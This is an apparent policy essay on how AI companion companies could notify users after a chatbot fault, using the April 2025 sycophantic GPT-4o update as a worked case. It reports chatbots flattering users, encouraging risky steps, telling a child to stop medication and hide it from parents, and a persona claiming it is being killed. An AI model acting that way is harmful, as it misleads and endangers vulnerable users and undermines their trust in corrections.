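A user needs to know what the chatbot did, when it did it, and what to do now. The company should describe the behaviour in ordinary words, with an example, and tell users that they did nothing wrong. It should also explain how to save the relevant chats, because users may want to show them to a doctor or a lawyer.

The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In a message to users, the company should give the date of the repair, label it as the repair date, and mark any date that is an estimate.

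A company could, it seems, publish a notice within 24 hours of the first repair and send personal messages within a week. If it finds someone in immediate danger, it should offer help the same day. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports that American nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours to notify their regulator of an incident, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report an escaped organism. Those reports go to specialists who expect rough information and ask for updates. A frightened user can't keep asking for updates, so the company should take slightly longer over a personal message and get it right. No study has tested the deadlines proposed here on chatbots, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

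The message should appear in the app, outside the character's voice, and also arrive by e-mail for people who have stopped using the app. The subject line and the preview on a locked phone should not reveal that the user has an AI companion, because many users have not told their partner about it.

Some users will immediately ask the companion whether the notice is true. If it answers that the company is lying, or that it and the user know better, the user may stop believing the notice. Before sending the notice, the company should test how the repaired persona answers that question, both in new conversations and in long ones with stored memories. A fixed answer that repeats the notice would be safest.

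Help should come from somewhere other than the product that failed. After the June subpoena, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now directs people in difficulty to "real-world resources and trusted human contacts" (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*). That is useful in ordinary times, but a user who has just learned that ChatGPT misled them has good reason to want help from a person. Users' families also need somewhere to write. When reports of chatbot-related delusions increased in 2025, users and their relatives sent a wave of e-mails to the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. Østergaard had warned about the danger two years earlier, but he had no access to anyone's chat records.

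### Finding affected users without reading everyone's chats

To find the people who received dangerous advice, the company may have to search conversations that users believed were private. This is the most serious objection to personal notices, and hiding names doesn't fully answer it, because Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

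The company can do a good deal without searching chats. Account records show who used the faulty version and on which days. Some users have also identified themselves by contacting the company. In its lawsuit, Kentucky cites an e-mail that one user sent to Character.AI's help centre. The e-mail alone was enough to show that this user needed a reply.

For everyone else, the company can ask before checking their conversations. The public notice could include a button that searches the user's conversations from the relevant dates and shows the result only to them. This respects the user's choice but will miss people who are too attached to the companion to press it. If the fault could kill someone, an automatic search seems justified as long as software looks only at the chatbot's replies from those dates, staff see only a small sample, and the company deletes the results once it has notified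 the affected users.

A company that uses its users' chats to improve its product is also in a weak position to object, on their behalf, to processing those chats to warn them. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations this way, and its memory feature was on by default. Users who have opted out of such uses have a stronger objection, and the button is the better method for them.

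### Could the notice make somebody worse?

A person in crisis may take a message about dangerous advice as another sign that they have ruined everything. Someone who believes their companion is alive may take it as proof that the company is silencing it. The chatbot replies quoted by the Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories include "They are killing me, it hurts". An e-mail announcing that engineers have removed a faulty personality is unlikely to reassure a user who has read that from a companion they love.

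Careful wording can reduce the risk. The message can ask the user to talk over any big decision with someone they trust, which is reasonable advice even for a person who rejects the rest of the message. It should not diagnose anybody, argue about whether the companion is conscious, or describe the old version as deleted. People who have recovered from such episodes, and the clinicians who treat them, should read drafts before the company sends any. The company can then send the message to a few thousand people, with staff ready to answer, and see how they respond before sending the rest.

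No published trial seems to have tested a written notice like this on people with delusions, so we don't know whether it would do more good than harm. Telling users nothing is also risky, because they then have only the chatbot's version of events. If a pilot of the notice goes badly, the company can offer the most fragile users a conversation with a person instead.

### Too many notices, too many lawsuits

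People who receive warnings every week stop reading them. Under the attorneys general's broad definitions, companies would send so many notices that users would miss the important ones. Companies can avoid this by reserving personal messages for faults that pass the test above and combining related faults in one message. If a company would still have to write to the same person every month, its product is probably unfit to be a companion, and the company should withdraw it.

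Lawyers will reasonably object that future claimants can use every notice as evidence. In May 2025, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the GPT-4o update. Seven months later, the attorneys general used its description of the fault almost word for word in their definition of sycophancy, and cited the account as evidence that developers knew about the danger.

But a company that says nothing can still be sued. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes two failure-to-warn claims, one under product liability and one under negligence. Matthew Platkin was one of the letter's four lead signatories as New Jersey's attorney general. He has since left office, and in March 2026 his new firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who blames ChatGPT for severe psychiatric harm (Redmond (2026), in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Prompt notice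 might also prevent some of the injuries that lead to lawsuits.

Legislators could reduce the legal risk of warning users. In England and Wales, an apology or an offer of treatment does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. A similar rule could stop claimants from using a notice as proof of fault while leaving them free to demand the test results and e-mails behind it. Without such a rule, a company that warns its users may pay more than a competitor that keeps quiet, which is the best argument for making warnings compulsory.

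### What if nobody knows the cause yet?

In the days after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI staff emphasised different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who pointed to the system message the update launched with. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, thought the company had not used people's feedback with enough nuance. In its later postmortem, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of training changes. If it had told users early on that the system message was to blame, it would have had to correct itself within the week.

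The first notice should leave out the cause or say that the company is still looking for it. A user deciding whether to restart a medicine doesn't need to know about reward signals. Similarly, companies filling in the European Commission's reporting form initially give only the likely cause and leave the root cause to the final report. Once a company has an explanation, it can publish it for people who want to test the repair.

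The company needs to know roughly which replies were dangerous before it messages users personally. If it can't yet tell, a wide public notice on the first day, followed later by personal messages to fewer people, would be better than a personal message that needlessly frightens millions.

### Children and their parents

Parents often don't know what a companion has written to their child, and the companion may have encouraged the child to keep it from them. In one case the attorneys general describe, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking mental health medication and then explained how to hide this from their parents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing information with parents, authorities or friends, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). If only the child sees a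 notice, the parents might still not find out.

The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories asked companies to publish a protocol for when they would tell parents about threats of violence, drug use and self-harm. California's new law requires such contact only in the most serious cases. A better default would be to notify a linked parent whenever a child has received sexual messages, encouragement to self-harm or advice to keep dangerous secrets, even if the company knows of no injury.

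The company should tell a child's parents what the fault was, when it happened and how to get help, but should not automatically give them the transcript. A 15-year-old may have told the companion that they are gay, or that their father hits them. Notifying a father who hits his child could be dangerous, so the company needs a way to hold back the notice and bring in a child-protection service. But if a suicidal child's parents are safe to contact, withholding the chats could keep a doctor from seeing what the companion had encouraged. Staff trained in child protection should decide whether to notify the parents and what to share, because no filter can decide this reliably.

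Teenagers should get their own message, at the same time as their parents or just before. It should be shorter than the adult version and make clear that they aren't in trouble. For children under 13, who are not supposed to be on most of these services, the parent's message matters more.

Many companies couldn't notify parents today because they don't know who the parents are. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but that doesn't necessarily give the company the parent's contact details. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. Notices are still needed for users of the teenage version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of that version's protections don't work as intended, according to Arab News' *Eight US states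 sue AI giant OpenAI*. If a child's account isn't linked to a parent, the company can message the child, suggest an adult to show the message to, and rely on the public notice and schools to reach the family.

### The April 2025 update, with notices

Because OpenAI has not disclosed how many people received the flattering version of GPT-4o, it is safest to plan for all 500 million weekly users. The company made its first repair late on Sunday 27 April, so the rule above would have required a public notice by late Monday.

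| Who | What they would get | How OpenAI would find them |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody who used ChatGPT, and people affected by someone else's chats | A public notice, on OpenAI's website and at the top of the app for two weeks | No search needed |
| People whom the faulty version encouraged to take a serious step, and those who had already written to the company | A personal message | A search of replies from those days, the self-check button, and OpenAI's own inbox |
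| People in the row above whose chats also suggest suicide, violence or a loss of touch with reality | A personal message that offers a conversation with a trained person | A further check by software, tested on a small sample |

The person whose "soggy cereal cafe" ChatGPT had praised would need only the public notice. The Reddit user who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop a medicine should have received a personal message, and so should the people whose excited e-mails had reached Altman in March. OpenAI had the names of those who e-mailed before it had searched anything. Anyone whose e-mail described a secret mission or months without sleep belonged in the last group.

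It would be a mistake to look for the last group by running a detector over all 500 million accounts. Let $b$ be the share of people who really are in danger, $s$ the share of them that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of everybody else that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are really in danger is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350,000 people out of 500 million. A good detector might catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. It would then flag about 5.3 million people, and 94% of those flags would be wrong.

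Starting from the chatbot's replies works much better. Suppose the faulty version encouraged a serious step for 2.5 million people, and 2% of them were in danger. The same detector would flag 69,500 people, about 65% of whom would be in danger. If one in ten of those flagged accepted a half-hour conversation, OpenAI would need around 87 trained staff for one 40-hour week, which would be well within its means. These figures are invented, apart from the 0.07% estimate and the total number of users, and the method would miss people whose chatbot only kept them company while they got worse.

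Even in this narrower group, about a third of the people would be there by mistake, so the message can't assume that anything is wrong with them. The version for people whom OpenAI offers a conversation could read:

> From 24 to 29 April, ChatGPT had a fault that made it flatter people and encourage risky ideas. Earlier versions may have done this too. You may have received replies like this. You did nothing wrong. Before acting on advice from that time, talk it over with someone you trust. If you stopped a medicine on ChatGPT's advice, call your doctor or pharmacist today. To talk to a trained person for free, tap Help. OpenAI staff wrote this message.

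This message is 78 words long. Everyone else in the personal group would get the same text without the sentence about a conversation. The line about medicines is there because it can be dangerous to stop some drugs suddenly or to restart them at the old dose, and a pharmacist can advise on either.

OpenAI's lawyers would probably object most to the sentence about earlier versions. It has to stay, because the version OpenAI restored also seems to have been too flattering. Without that sentence, someone whose delusion began in early April would read the dates and conclude that their ChatGPT had been working properly.
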